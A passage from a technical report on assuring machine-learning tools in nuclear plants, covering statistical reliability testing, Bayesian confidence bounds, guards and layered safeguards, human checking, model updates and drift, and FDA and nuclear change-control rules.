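| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
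|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 64 |
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 660 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 6,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 66,000 |

The tester has to choose the column before testing starts. Someone who plans 46,000 tests, sees a failure and then continues to 66,000 gives a bad tool a second chance to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly passing it from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developer retrains the model to correct the failure, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

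A tool also has to be much more reliable than claimed if it is to have a good chance of passing. For a 90% chance of getting through 46,000 tests without a failure, it must fail at most about once in 440,000 demands.

The turbine hall had six leaks in nine months, or about eight a year. At that rate, collecting 4,600 real leaks would take 575 years. Even collecting the 44 needed to rule out a miss rate of one in ten would take more than five years.

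### What the formula assumes

The tests must include each kind of demand in the same proportion as it occurs in service. This matters for any software, but more for a learned model, which usually works best on the inputs that were most common in training. Suppose the leak detector misses 1% of leaks at full power and 20% at reduced power. If the share of leaks that occur at reduced power rises from 1% to 10%, the overall miss rate rises from 1.2% to 2.9%, even though neither the model nor the list of permitted conditions has changed.

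The tests must also be independent. Failures can cluster, for example when inputs drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there for a while (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). If 46,000 test recordings come from only 100 leaks, and the model detects each leak either in every recording or in none, the developer has in effect run 100 tests. A perfect score then rules out only miss rates above about one in 22, whereas 46,000 independent tests would rule out rates above about one in 10,000.

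Someone has to judge every result correctly. Software can often check a conventional program's output against a calculated answer, but Adelard points out that most AI tests need a person to supply or review the answer. At a minute each, reviewing 46,000 recordings would take about 770 hours. Wrongly passing one failure in 50 has little effect, but if one recording in 1,000 has the wrong label, labelling errors are ten times as common as the failures the test is meant to rule out.

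Finally, the model must stay the same throughout the tests and in service.

### Where testing runs out

Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a program would have to run to justify such a figure. If it has run for T hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it survives another t hours is T / (T + t). To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must therefore already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

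A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If all n of its previous projects succeeded, and on the same assumption of no other knowledge, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short. Few developers of AI for nuclear plants have ten comparable projects.

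NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a single failure.

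They also found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, which include some nuclear equipment. Their aircraft computer handles ten inputs a second, so it has to be right an enormous number of times per flight. A system that receives one input a month has to handle far fewer inputs correctly, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A reactor's shutdown system also acts rarely, and 46,000 simulated demands at a tenth of a second each would take less than 80 minutes.

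In a later newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They warned that the main doubt then moves to the simulator and to the method for deciding which outputs are right. Engineers may be able to settle that doubt for a model that uses pressure and temperature data. For a model that uses sound recorded in a turbine hall, 46,000 simulated leaks would mostly test the simulation rather than the model.

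They also complained that people quoted them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on how reliable any software can be shown to be. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the testing budget and the other evidence.

### Adding what is known before the tests

Assessors can include other evidence through Bayesian inference, by stating how probable different failure rates are before testing and then updating those probabilities as results arrive. Few assessors could honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced what became known as conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor has to specify much less.

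Suppose a licensee wants to claim that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Its evidence before testing justifies θ = 90% confidence that the tool fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and the licensee assumes nothing else. Of all the beliefs consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing. That belief is a 90% chance that the tool fails exactly once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails very slightly more than once in 10,000. A tool that only just violates the claim would be expected to pass more tests before failing than any other tool that violates it.

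After n tests without failure, the licensee's confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

where ε is one in 100,000 and b is one in 10,000. The number of tests needed to reach 99% depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence before testing | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 50% | 51,100 |
| 10% | 75,500 |

Strong earlier evidence considerably reduces the testing needed, but AI developers can usually supply less such evidence than developers of conventional software. A licensee would therefore struggle to defend a starting figure of 90% for a neural network. The calculation still shows how much extra testing is needed to make up for the missing evidence.

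The same approach can predict future performance. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest possible chance that a tool will handle a given number of further demands without failing. With the 90% starting confidence above and 46,000 failure-free tests, that chance is at least 98.9% for the next 1,000 demands. The worst-case belief differs for each kind of claim, so a licensee can't reuse the one it found for the failure rate.

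All these figures still assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad note earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect. Salako and Zhao include doubt about independence in their calculation and find that, without enough confidence at the start, a long run of successes eventually reduces confidence in the tool. They also find that in some cases a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. This may be because a tool whose failures cluster can have a very long run without failures and still be unreliable. A few isolated failures suggest a higher failure rate, but they are also evidence against clustering.

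### Is there really no method?

The formula for failure-free tests can put a number on how likely an AI component is to fail. It doesn't depend on how the tool works inside, so it applies equally well to a neural network and a simple device such as a thermostat. The 2024 statement by CNSC, ONR and NRC that no such method yet existed is therefore wrong if taken literally. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its top safety level, though it accepts that showing extreme reliability this way is very difficult.

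A worked method for AI has also existed since at least 2022. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a camera system that must recognise stop signs on German roads. The target is to show, with 99.99% confidence, that the system misses no more than one sign in 500 without giving a warning. When tested on 100,000 representative pictures of stop signs, the system passes if it misses fewer than 149.

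They then correct for things that a simple test ignores. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. They suppose that this affects one use in 2,000 and that the system fails every time. They also suppose that one label in 1,000 is wrong and that each wrong label hides a failure, which on its own cuts the permitted misses from 148 to 63. In the other direction, the system gets credit for failures that it flags while driving, and for using satellite navigation to notice that it has left Germany. The highest failure rate that the test may show changes as follows:

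| Included in the calculation | All labels correct | One label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Warnings that catch 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Satellite position check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In the example, the system's warnings flag 85 of about 200 failures, or 42%, but they get credit for only 30%, the share that can be claimed with 99.99% confidence. Kläs and colleagues give no credit to more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions.

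The numbers are illustrative, and the figure for use outside the intended conditions is the least well supported because it has to come partly from expert judgement. If that figure were really one in 400 instead of one in 2,000, the system would miss its target even with a perfect test score, unless it could detect those uses. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) makes the same point about nuclear tools and says that the likelihood of failure on unfamiliar inputs may be very difficult to estimate.

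The regulators' statement is therefore true only in a narrower form. Existing methods can support a modest reliability figure for a fixed model in well-understood conditions, but nobody has shown how to reach the figures that reactor protection needs without assumptions that are as hard to justify as the result. This matters to developers because an inspector who takes the statement literally might ignore a sound statistical test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all, and that where it is possible, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

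### Claiming less for the model

The usual solution is to claim low reliability for the model and rely more on the equipment around it. A claim of one failure in ten needs only 44 tests without a failure, but ONR already expects a two-part justification at that level if the system depends on software. Some safety cases make no reliability claim for the model at all.

The simplest arrangement is to limit the model's outputs so that none can do harm. Suppose a model sets the flow of cooling water to a store of radioactive waste, and a conventional controller replaces any setting below 40 litres a second with 40 and any above 60 with 60. If the licensee can show that the store is safe at every flow in that range, it doesn't need to know how often the model is wrong. Adelard also mentions physical limits, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain point.

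The licensee has to consider sequences of outputs as well as single ones. Adelard warns that learned models can be unusually sensitive to noise, which may make the output oscillate when the input is nearly constant. A flow that swings between 40 and 60 every few seconds stays within the limits but may wear out the valve. If the model controls two things, every combination of permitted settings must be safe.

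Limits work less well for a tool whose dangerous failure looks like a normal output. When the leak detector misses a leak, it reports "no leak", which is also the right answer nearly all the time, so no limit on its output would help. Only separate information, such as a humidity reading or an inspection, can reveal the error. Adelard rates a tool's risk one level higher when conventional monitors or people would not notice its failures, unless those failures have no effect on safety.

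### Guards

A guard can block or override model outputs that could do harm. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) gives an example safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent reactor fuel. The robot uses machine learning to navigate, and the hazard considered is a collision with the pond or its contents.

Anderson and Dennis's guard is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. The guard is so simple that engineers can calculate its failure probability from its parts, and Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a licensee could use this approach now. Their safety case makes only a minimal claim for the machine learning, that it will keep the robot from hitting things too often, since frequent stops would wear out the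 switches or tempt the operator to disable them.

Anderson and Dennis's alternative guard would let the robot steer away instead of stopping. It adds a second sensor, such as ultrasound, and either the sensor or the image classifier can trigger evasive action. A controller with written rules then chooses the manoeuvre, and engineers can check those rules mathematically. The tools for this check are still academic software, so Anderson and Dennis class the guard as a medium-term option.

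When a guard intervenes, it must be able to put the system into a safe state. A surveying robot can simply stop, but a cooling system has to keep running. Adelard notes that a conventional system can rarely take over the AI's whole task, but it can often do a cruder version, such as running the cooling at full flow until someone arrives.

Adelard is sceptical of guards that rely on the model's own confidence score. The score is part of the model or depends on its outputs, so it shares most of the model's problems. Adelard advises against using it as a probability in any reliability calculation.

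### Splitting the reliability

Suppose that overheating in the waste store must happen less than once in 100,000 years, and that the store has no flow limits. The licensee divides the work as follows:

- The model sets a dangerously low flow no more than once a year.
- A conventional override raises the flow when the water gets too warm. It fails on one demand in 1,000.
- A separate emergency supply opens if the temperature keeps rising. It fails on one demand in 100.

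If the failures are independent, overheating happens 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 times a year, which just meets the target. On its own, the model would have to run for about 460,000 years without a dangerous output to support that figure at 99% confidence. With the safeguards, it needs only 4.6 years, and it can run in the background during that time while the existing controller stays in charge. A site with 12 similar stores could collect this evidence in under five months, provided that the model's failures in one store are independent of its failures in the others.

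Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities underestimates the risk when two layers can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose the override and the emergency supply use the same thermometer, which causes half of the override's failures. Both layers then fail together on one demand in 2,000. The store overheats about once in 2,000 years, or 50 times as often as calculated by multiplication, even though each layer on its own is as reliable as before.

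It is worse if the model uses that thermometer too, because a single fault can then create the need for protection and disable it. When the thermometer reads too low, the model reduces the flow and neither safeguard reacts. If the thermometer fails this way once in 50 years, the store overheats once in 50 years, whatever the other figures are.

The model and the override can fail from a common cause even if they share no physical parts. If engineers set the override's temperature limit with the same simulator that produced the model's training data, an error in the simulator affects both. Littlewood and Strigini describe a less obvious cause, which is that some cases are harder than others. Two systems tend to fail on the same hard cases, even when separate teams build them with no contact.

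For example, suppose that 90% of cases are easy and two systems never fail on them, while each system fails on one in ten of the remaining hard cases. Each system then fails on one case in 100 overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. But the hard cases are the same for both systems, and they fail together on one in 100 of those, so the true joint failure rate is one in 1,000, ten times the multiplied figure.

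Experiments with separately written programs supported this reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini report that using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Training a second neural network on the same data is likely to help even less. Adelard suggests that changing the order or selection of the training data may add a little variety, but the effect is unpredictable. Neither change would correct a wrong label or a missing requirement.

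In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidance did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for the whole protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor as one failure in a billion demands. Two software systems that each met the 1-in-10,000 limit would together reach only one in 100 million, even if they failed independently. An AI component in such a system would therefore start out credited with less of the required reliability than the conventional software beside it.

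### A person as the safeguard

In many designs, the last layer is a person who checks the output. Adelard considers this the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear plants, with the person approving either all of the tool's decisions or only the important ones. A safety case can treat the person like any other layer and assign a probability that they will miss a wrong output. That probability needs evidence about the person and tool together, because the tool can change how carefully the person checks.

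CNSC, ONR and NRC say that staff may distrust an AI tool and second-guess everything it produces, or may come to assume that it is always right and stop checking. In present control rooms, operators can memorise the logic circuits and use other instruments to recognise a false reading, but they can't do this with a neural network. The regulators don't estimate how common either problem is.

In an invented example, a model sorts 10,000 condition reports a year by severity and grades 100 serious ones as minor. An engineer who reads those 100 without the model's grade would catch 90 and miss 10. If the same engineer sees the grade first and catches only half, 50 go unnoticed. A safety case that uses the engineer's unaided performance would then underestimate the number of missed serious reports by a factor of five.

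The licensee could measure the true figure by planting errors. Staff would use the tool as normal, and the organisers would secretly replace some correct grades with wrong ones. By the testing formula, catching 44 planted errors out of 44 would show at 99% confidence that staff catch at least 90%. Several details affect what such a trial is worth:

- If one report in 100 has a planted error, as in real use, the trial needs 4,400 reports. At one in five it needs only 220, but staff soon learn to expect errors and look harder than they normally would.
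- A trial in the first week measures the attention people pay to a new tool. The licensee should repeat it after months in which the tool has nearly always been right.
- All 44 errors could go to one careful engineer on a quiet day. The trial should include different people, night shifts and busy periods.
- The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. Absurd grades are easy to catch, while a report that misled the model may also mislead a person.

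The organisers would have to correct every inserted error before it reached the plant. They should also count how often staff overrule a correct grade, because a person who rejects half of the tool's output would catch many errors but would not be much use as a check.

Adelard separates noticing an error from reporting it, finding its cause and stopping the harm. A person has to do at least the last of these in time, so if a tool acts within seconds, a good score in an unhurried trial is weak evidence that the person would succeed.

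Adelard considers an explanation from the tool useful only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and finds that current methods do not achieve this. It expects operators to be able, in effect, to do the task themselves. That ability may fade once the tool does most of the work, so a licensee that relies on human checks also has to give operators practice without the tool.

One safeguard is to make engineers record their own grade before they see the model's. This should keep the two judgements more independent, but it saves no labour. The model then becomes a second check on the engineer, which may still be worth having.

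### What the safeguards cost

Every limit that makes a tool easier to justify also makes it less useful. The pond robot with whiskers stops at an obstacle that a cleverer robot would steer around. A cooling model limited to between 40 and 60 litres a second can't choose 65 on the one hot day when that would be best. A licensee could go further and accept only inputs that the developer had already tested, but Adelard points out that the model would then lose much of its ability to deal with new cases, which is one of the main benefits of AI.

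Safety alone is not a reason to install a model. As Adelard observes, a random number generator would also be safe behind good enough limits. To show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the licensee has to show that the model does something useful that a simpler controller would not. The licensee therefore still needs some evidence about the model's performance, though at a much more modest level.

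Tools that operate within strict limits can still pass that test. Adelard finds optimisation particularly suitable because a model can reduce temperature swings or the stress on a robot's joints while using only settings known to be safe. Even a tool that is wrong most of the time may be acceptable if its answers are easy to check. If a model proposes 1,000 designs for a component, only one has to be good, provided that conventional analysis can identify it. Kläs and colleagues similarly argue that a warning system with a high chance of failing to go off may be better than none if people previously accepted the risk without any warning.

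Even a robot with a crude guard can also reduce workers' radiation dose. Suppose two people survey a fuel pond once a month and each receives 0.5 millisieverts per survey, for a combined 12 millisieverts a year. A robot does the surveys instead, but its whiskers stop it so often that someone has to retrieve it after one survey in four, receiving 0.4 millisieverts each time. The combined dose falls to 1.2 millisieverts a year. If someone had to retrieve it after every survey, the combined dose would still be only 4.8 millisieverts.

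The result would reverse if retrieving the robot exposed workers to enough radiation. At 1.5 millisieverts per retrieval, retrieving it after every survey would expose them to 18 millisieverts a year, more than doing the surveys by hand. The licensee therefore needs figures for both how often the guard will stop the robot and how often it will fail to stop it.

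## Changing the tool after approval

The licensee will eventually want to change the leak detector, perhaps because it misses leaks from one make of valve. The developer ran the tests in the safety case on the old version, so someone has to decide how much of that evidence still holds for the new one.

### Why a local fix is hard

When engineers change conventional software, they begin with an impact analysis, tracing which parts of the program depend on the changed lines and repeating the tests that cover those parts. They can't isolate the affected parts of a retrained model in this way, because retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for every input. Adelard advises licensees to expect an update to remove old errors and add new ones, some with no apparent connection to the change.

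The overall score can hide this. Suppose the old and new versions of a tool each make 200 errors on the same 10,000 test cases. If they are wrong on the same 200 cases, the update has added no errors. If the two sets of errors don't overlap at all, the update has corrected 200 errors and added 200 others. Anything in between is possible, and the error rate is 2% every time. With 150 new errors, for example, the results would be:

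| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,650 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 150 | 50 |

If the tool has only two possible outputs, these versions agree on 97% of cases. This offers little reassurance, because any two versions with 200 errors each must agree on at least 96%.

A regulator should therefore ask for both versions' results on the same cases, along with a list of the new errors, including what each could lead to in the plant and whether the existing safeguards would catch it. New errors can be more dangerous than old ones of the same kind, because staff learn to work around a tool's known weaknesses. For example, operators who know that the detector misses leaks from one make of valve can inspect those valves by hand, but they can't do this for a weakness they don't know about. Adelard adds that the licensee may have to repeat the hazard analysis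 if testing reveals new errors.

To show at 99% confidence that an update causes errors in fewer than 1 in 100 of the cases the old version handled correctly, the developer needs to test it on about 460 independent cases of that kind and find no errors, by the formula for failure-free tests. The leak detector's developer has recordings of only six real leaks.

### Deliberate updates

The licensee knows about a deliberate update in advance, unless a supplier changes the model without notice. To assess the update's impact, the developer should list every difference in data, labels, code and settings, then compare the old and new versions case by case. Some new errors may come only from the usual variation between training runs, but the licensee still has to deal with them.

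Revalidation starts with rerunning the whole test set, which takes little work once people have labelled it. If the developer found the valve problem through the test recordings and then trained the tool on them, the developer needs new recordings for testing.

The new version can then run in the background alongside the approved one for a few weeks, and staff would need to check only the recordings on which the two disagree. This finds new errors with little staff time, but it doesn't reveal leaks that both versions miss. The licensee should also keep the old version ready to reinstall.

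### Changes elsewhere in the plant

A new sensor can invalidate the evidence even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a technician replaces a broken microphone with a newer type that picks up more high-frequency sound. It's a better microphone by the usual standards, but the model has never processed recordings from that type.

Such changes are easy to overlook, because the people who make them may not know that a model depends on the equipment. The licensee could add a question to its plant modification form about whether the work affects anything an AI tool measures. The form would also have to cover changes to the surroundings, such as a hissing noise from a new compressor.

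To assess the impact, engineers could mount both types of microphone side by side for two weeks. Each would make 20,160 recordings, and they would compare the model's outputs on each pair. They would also play recorded leaks through a loudspeaker, since there may be no real leak during the two weeks. If the outputs match closely, a short test report may be enough. If they don't, the licensee can look for a microphone of the old type or have the developer retrain the model, which counts as a deliberate update. Adelard likewise concludes that the AI will need an update if the licensee can't show that the existing training and test data suit the new conditions.

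### Gradual drift

Operating conditions can drift without anyone deciding to change them, as valves wear, dust collects on microphones, or the plant spends more time at reduced power. A change in how often each condition occurs can lower the tool's performance, so Adelard wants the operating envelope to state these frequencies as well as the limits. Narrowly focused training data may give better results at first but leave the model more vulnerable to drift.

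The licensee can monitor the inputs, for example by comparing each month's background noise with the noise in the training recordings. This comparison needs no labels, but it can pick up changes that don't affect the model's accuracy and miss drops in accuracy that occur without an obvious change in the noise.

False alarms are a more direct measure, since operators check every alarm. If the detector normally raises two false alarms a day, it will average 56 in four weeks. If false alarms occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 56, or about 7.5, so a count above 78 would rarely happen by chance and should trigger an investigation.

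Missed leaks are much harder to monitor. If there are eight leaks in a year, the chance of exactly one miss is 28% for a detector that misses 5% of leaks and 34% for one that misses 20%. One known miss is therefore almost no evidence of which rate is right, and the licensee may never learn of some misses. Playing the same recorded leaks through loudspeakers every month would give an earlier warning.

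*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the tool was raising spurious alerts.

Slower declines can be harder to see. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built models from one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on records from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they overestimated the risk itself. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the neural network and random forest. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would not have noticed the overestimate.

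Official US data can't show how common such declines are. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that gradual degradation is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database doesn't capture it.

### Why learning in service is usually excluded

A model that keeps learning could in principle correct for drift by itself. But its behaviour would keep moving away from what the developer tested, so Adelard would allow continuous learning only where the plant can tolerate anything the model might learn to do.

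A model that keeps learning during operation may also learn from wrong labels. If the leak detector treated every recording as "no leak" unless an operator confirmed a leak, it would gradually learn to ignore the leaks that nobody notices. It is safer to collect recordings during operation, have people check the labels, and release a retrained version only after testing it.

### The US predetermined change control plan

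The FDA can approve some updates before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

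The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- A description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. For each, the manufacturer states whether software or a person will implement it, and whether it will apply to all devices or only to certain sites.
- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass criteria.
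- An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The FDA issued a new version under the same title in August 2025, which keeps these three elements.

The manufacturer must compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Comparison with the original would prevent small declines from adding up. If updates were compared only with the previous version, and passed when their detection rate was no more than two percentage points lower, five updates could leave the device ten points worse than the original without failing a test. If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

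One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for patients in intensive care. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a stated margin. The retrained model turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer can't advertise this under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

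In another example, the plan allows the manufacturer to extend software for examining skin lesions to new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Using a heat-sensing camera falls outside the plan, and so does making a version for patients instead of doctors. In a third example, the plan covers retraining a tool that recommends ventilator settings, but the retraining falls outside the plan because the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one specified.

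Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission. Selling a device after departing from its plan can be illegal, although the guidance itself is not binding. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to *AEGIS*, and the models on the market were generally locked. It is unclear how many of the devices have a change control plan. It should be possible to count them, since the FDA names each authorised plan in the device's authorisation letter.

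Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one documented example of an updated tool. Its second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The manufacturer, IMVARIA, took part in the study.

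| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Correctly cleared, of 217 patients without it | 188 | 191 |

The versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients and differed on ten. Version 2 had six more correct results, so it must have corrected eight errors and added two. Version 1 made 78 errors and version 2 made 72, so they could have disagreed on as many as 150 patients. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of similarity than the 97% agreement in the earlier example.

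However, the pass criterion was lenient, because the manufacturer only had to show that version 2 was less than ten percentage points worse than version 1. A true fall in sensitivity from 41% to 32% would be within that margin, although the tool would then miss more than a fifth of the cases it used to find. The manufacturer also reused the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse a test set how they will avoid learning too much about it.

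Plans work only for changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices in the European Union, says that developers of innovative devices often can't foresee changes, and that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to keep their models static. The EU's AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

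In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that developers could rerun benchmarks on generative AI devices they have modified. Some developers use a language model to grade outputs and choose between updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) observes that the FDA doesn't specify what evidence such a choice needs, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation.

### When a nuclear licensee needs permission

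Nuclear regulators don't approve every modification either. Condition 22 of the standard British site licence requires the licensee to control any modification to existing plant that may affect safety, classify it by safety significance, and document why it is safe. ONR can require the licensee to obtain consent before starting a modification or moving from one stage to the next. In practice, licensees classify a modification by what could happen if it were designed or carried out badly.

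In the United States, a licensee must get a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of the eight criteria in section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations. One is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. Another is the possibility of a malfunction whose result differs from any in the plant's safety analysis.

A retrained leak detector may miss different leaks, but the result of each miss is the same as before, so new errors don't automatically meet the second criterion. The first criterion is harder to judge because, without an accurate failure rate for the old model, a licensee will struggle to show that any increase is minimal.

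Both procedures apply to planned updates and to changes such as a new microphone. Because nobody proposes drift as a modification, it may not start either procedure until the licensee notices it and decides to retrain the model or restrict its use. The safety case therefore needs a separate trigger for drift, such as the limit of 78 false alarms in four weeks.

The nuclear approach differs from the FDA's plan mainly in that a nuclear licensee classifies each change as it comes up, while a medical manufacturer agrees the permitted changes and their tests in advance. The nuclear approach copes better with unforeseen changes, but the developer may not know beforehand what result will be good enough. A licensee could combine the two by including a retraining procedure and pass criteria in the original safety case. ONR could then comment on them early, while keeping its power to require consent.

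Whichever procedure applies, the licensee shouldn't classify a retraining as minor just because it adds little data. Retraining with even 1% more recordings produces a new model that could fail in any way the old one could.

### How much to revalidate

Adelard says that any change to the data, algorithm or training process will probably require complete revalidation. It warns that AI may be practical only for systems that the licensee expects to change very little.

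ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is less demanding. It reports on a project in which regulators, licensees and AI specialists worked through mock safety cases for two uses of AI. It concludes that not every change requires complete revalidation and that a proportionate impact assessment should determine how much is needed. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and it gives no thresholds for making that decision.

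The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Adelard's default is most convincing when the weights change, while ONR is discussing changes of every kind. A licensee could justify a smaller scope in several situations:

- The model and its inputs are the same. If the licensee replaces only the screen that displays alarms, matching hashes show that the weights haven't changed, and the tests can concentrate on the display.
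- The outputs are the same. After a computer replacement, the licensee can show this by rerunning the stored recordings.
- The design limits which inputs the change can affect. Fibresolve still uses the version 1 model for patients with no lung-capacity measurement. That was 29 of the 300 patients, and the old evidence remains valid for them as long as the software selects the right model.
- A guard makes every output safe. The licensee then has to check that the new model doesn't trigger the guard too often, but needs much less evidence about individual errors.

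A similar overall score or a small change to the training data isn't enough to justify reusing the approved version's evidence. Rerunning all the stored tests is a sensible minimum for any retrained model because it takes little effort. Avoiding new site trials and new tests of how well staff catch errors saves more. But skipping the staff tests is reasonable only if the new version's mistakes resemble the old ones, since staff may not notice an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

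### Updating the safety case from operating data

Each change can also leave the safety case out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of the upkeep. Its example is a hypothetical robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and at a higher threshold it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it.

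Engineers describe the robot as a set of states, such as its location and battery charge, with a probability for each move between them. A program called PRISM then calculates, for example, how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden area. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote software that reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties to check. The software then rebuilds the corresponding part of the safety argument, with one claim for each property and the new result as evidence. This prevents copying errors and keeps outdated results out of the argument.

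They also describe how operating data could update the argument. Monitors would check assumptions about the sensors, and a claim would reopen if an assumption failed or if confidence in the claim fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After a change, engineers would classify the claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first. For the leak detector, a rise in false alarms could reopen the claim that operators have time to check every alarm.

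The monitoring and the extension of the method to components that learn are still future work. The existing software rebuilds an argument from design calculations, so it hasn't yet shown that operating data can keep an AI tool's safety case up to date. People still have to link the results of a second verification program to the argument and add the labels that the monitors would use.

Even with working monitors, people would still have to make judgements. Several of the calculations produce a probability without a pass mark, so a person has to decide whether, say, a 2% chance of entering a forbidden area is acceptable. Someone also has to choose which assumptions to monitor, and the software can't reopen a claim in response to a hazard that nobody included. When the software reopens a claim, the licensee must decide whether to stop using the tool while engineers investigate.

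Operating data can also justify fewer safeguards. ONR suggests starting with strict controls while the AI's reliability is uncertain, then relaxing those that prove unnecessarily onerous in operation. For example, a licensee might stop weekly manual inspections if, over two years, they found no leak that the detector had missed. At eight leaks a year, that record covers only about 16 leaks. Detecting all 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses one leak in six. Once the inspections stop, the licensee also loses its main way of discovering missed leaks.

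## Evidence for models bought from suppliers, including language models that draft licensing documents

A licensee has far less control over a pre-trained model than over a leak detector it commissioned itself. It can decide when to retrain the detector, but another company chose the data for the pre-trained model and may change or withdraw it. Training a large language model costs more than most nuclear companies could justify, so tools that draft licensing documents mostly rely on models from a few technology companies.

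### From model maker to licensee

The collaboration that Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced with Microsoft shows how many organisations can be involved in drafting a licensing document with a language model. OpenAI trained the model, GPT-4o, and Microsoft hosted it and built a drafting tool around it. The laboratory (INL), a US government centre for nuclear research, supplied the reactor documents and wrote the instructions for each section. In commercial use, a licensee would submit the resulting document to the regulator and take responsibility for it.

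Evidence can disappear at every step:

| Organisation | What it knows | What may never reach the licensee |
|---|---|---|
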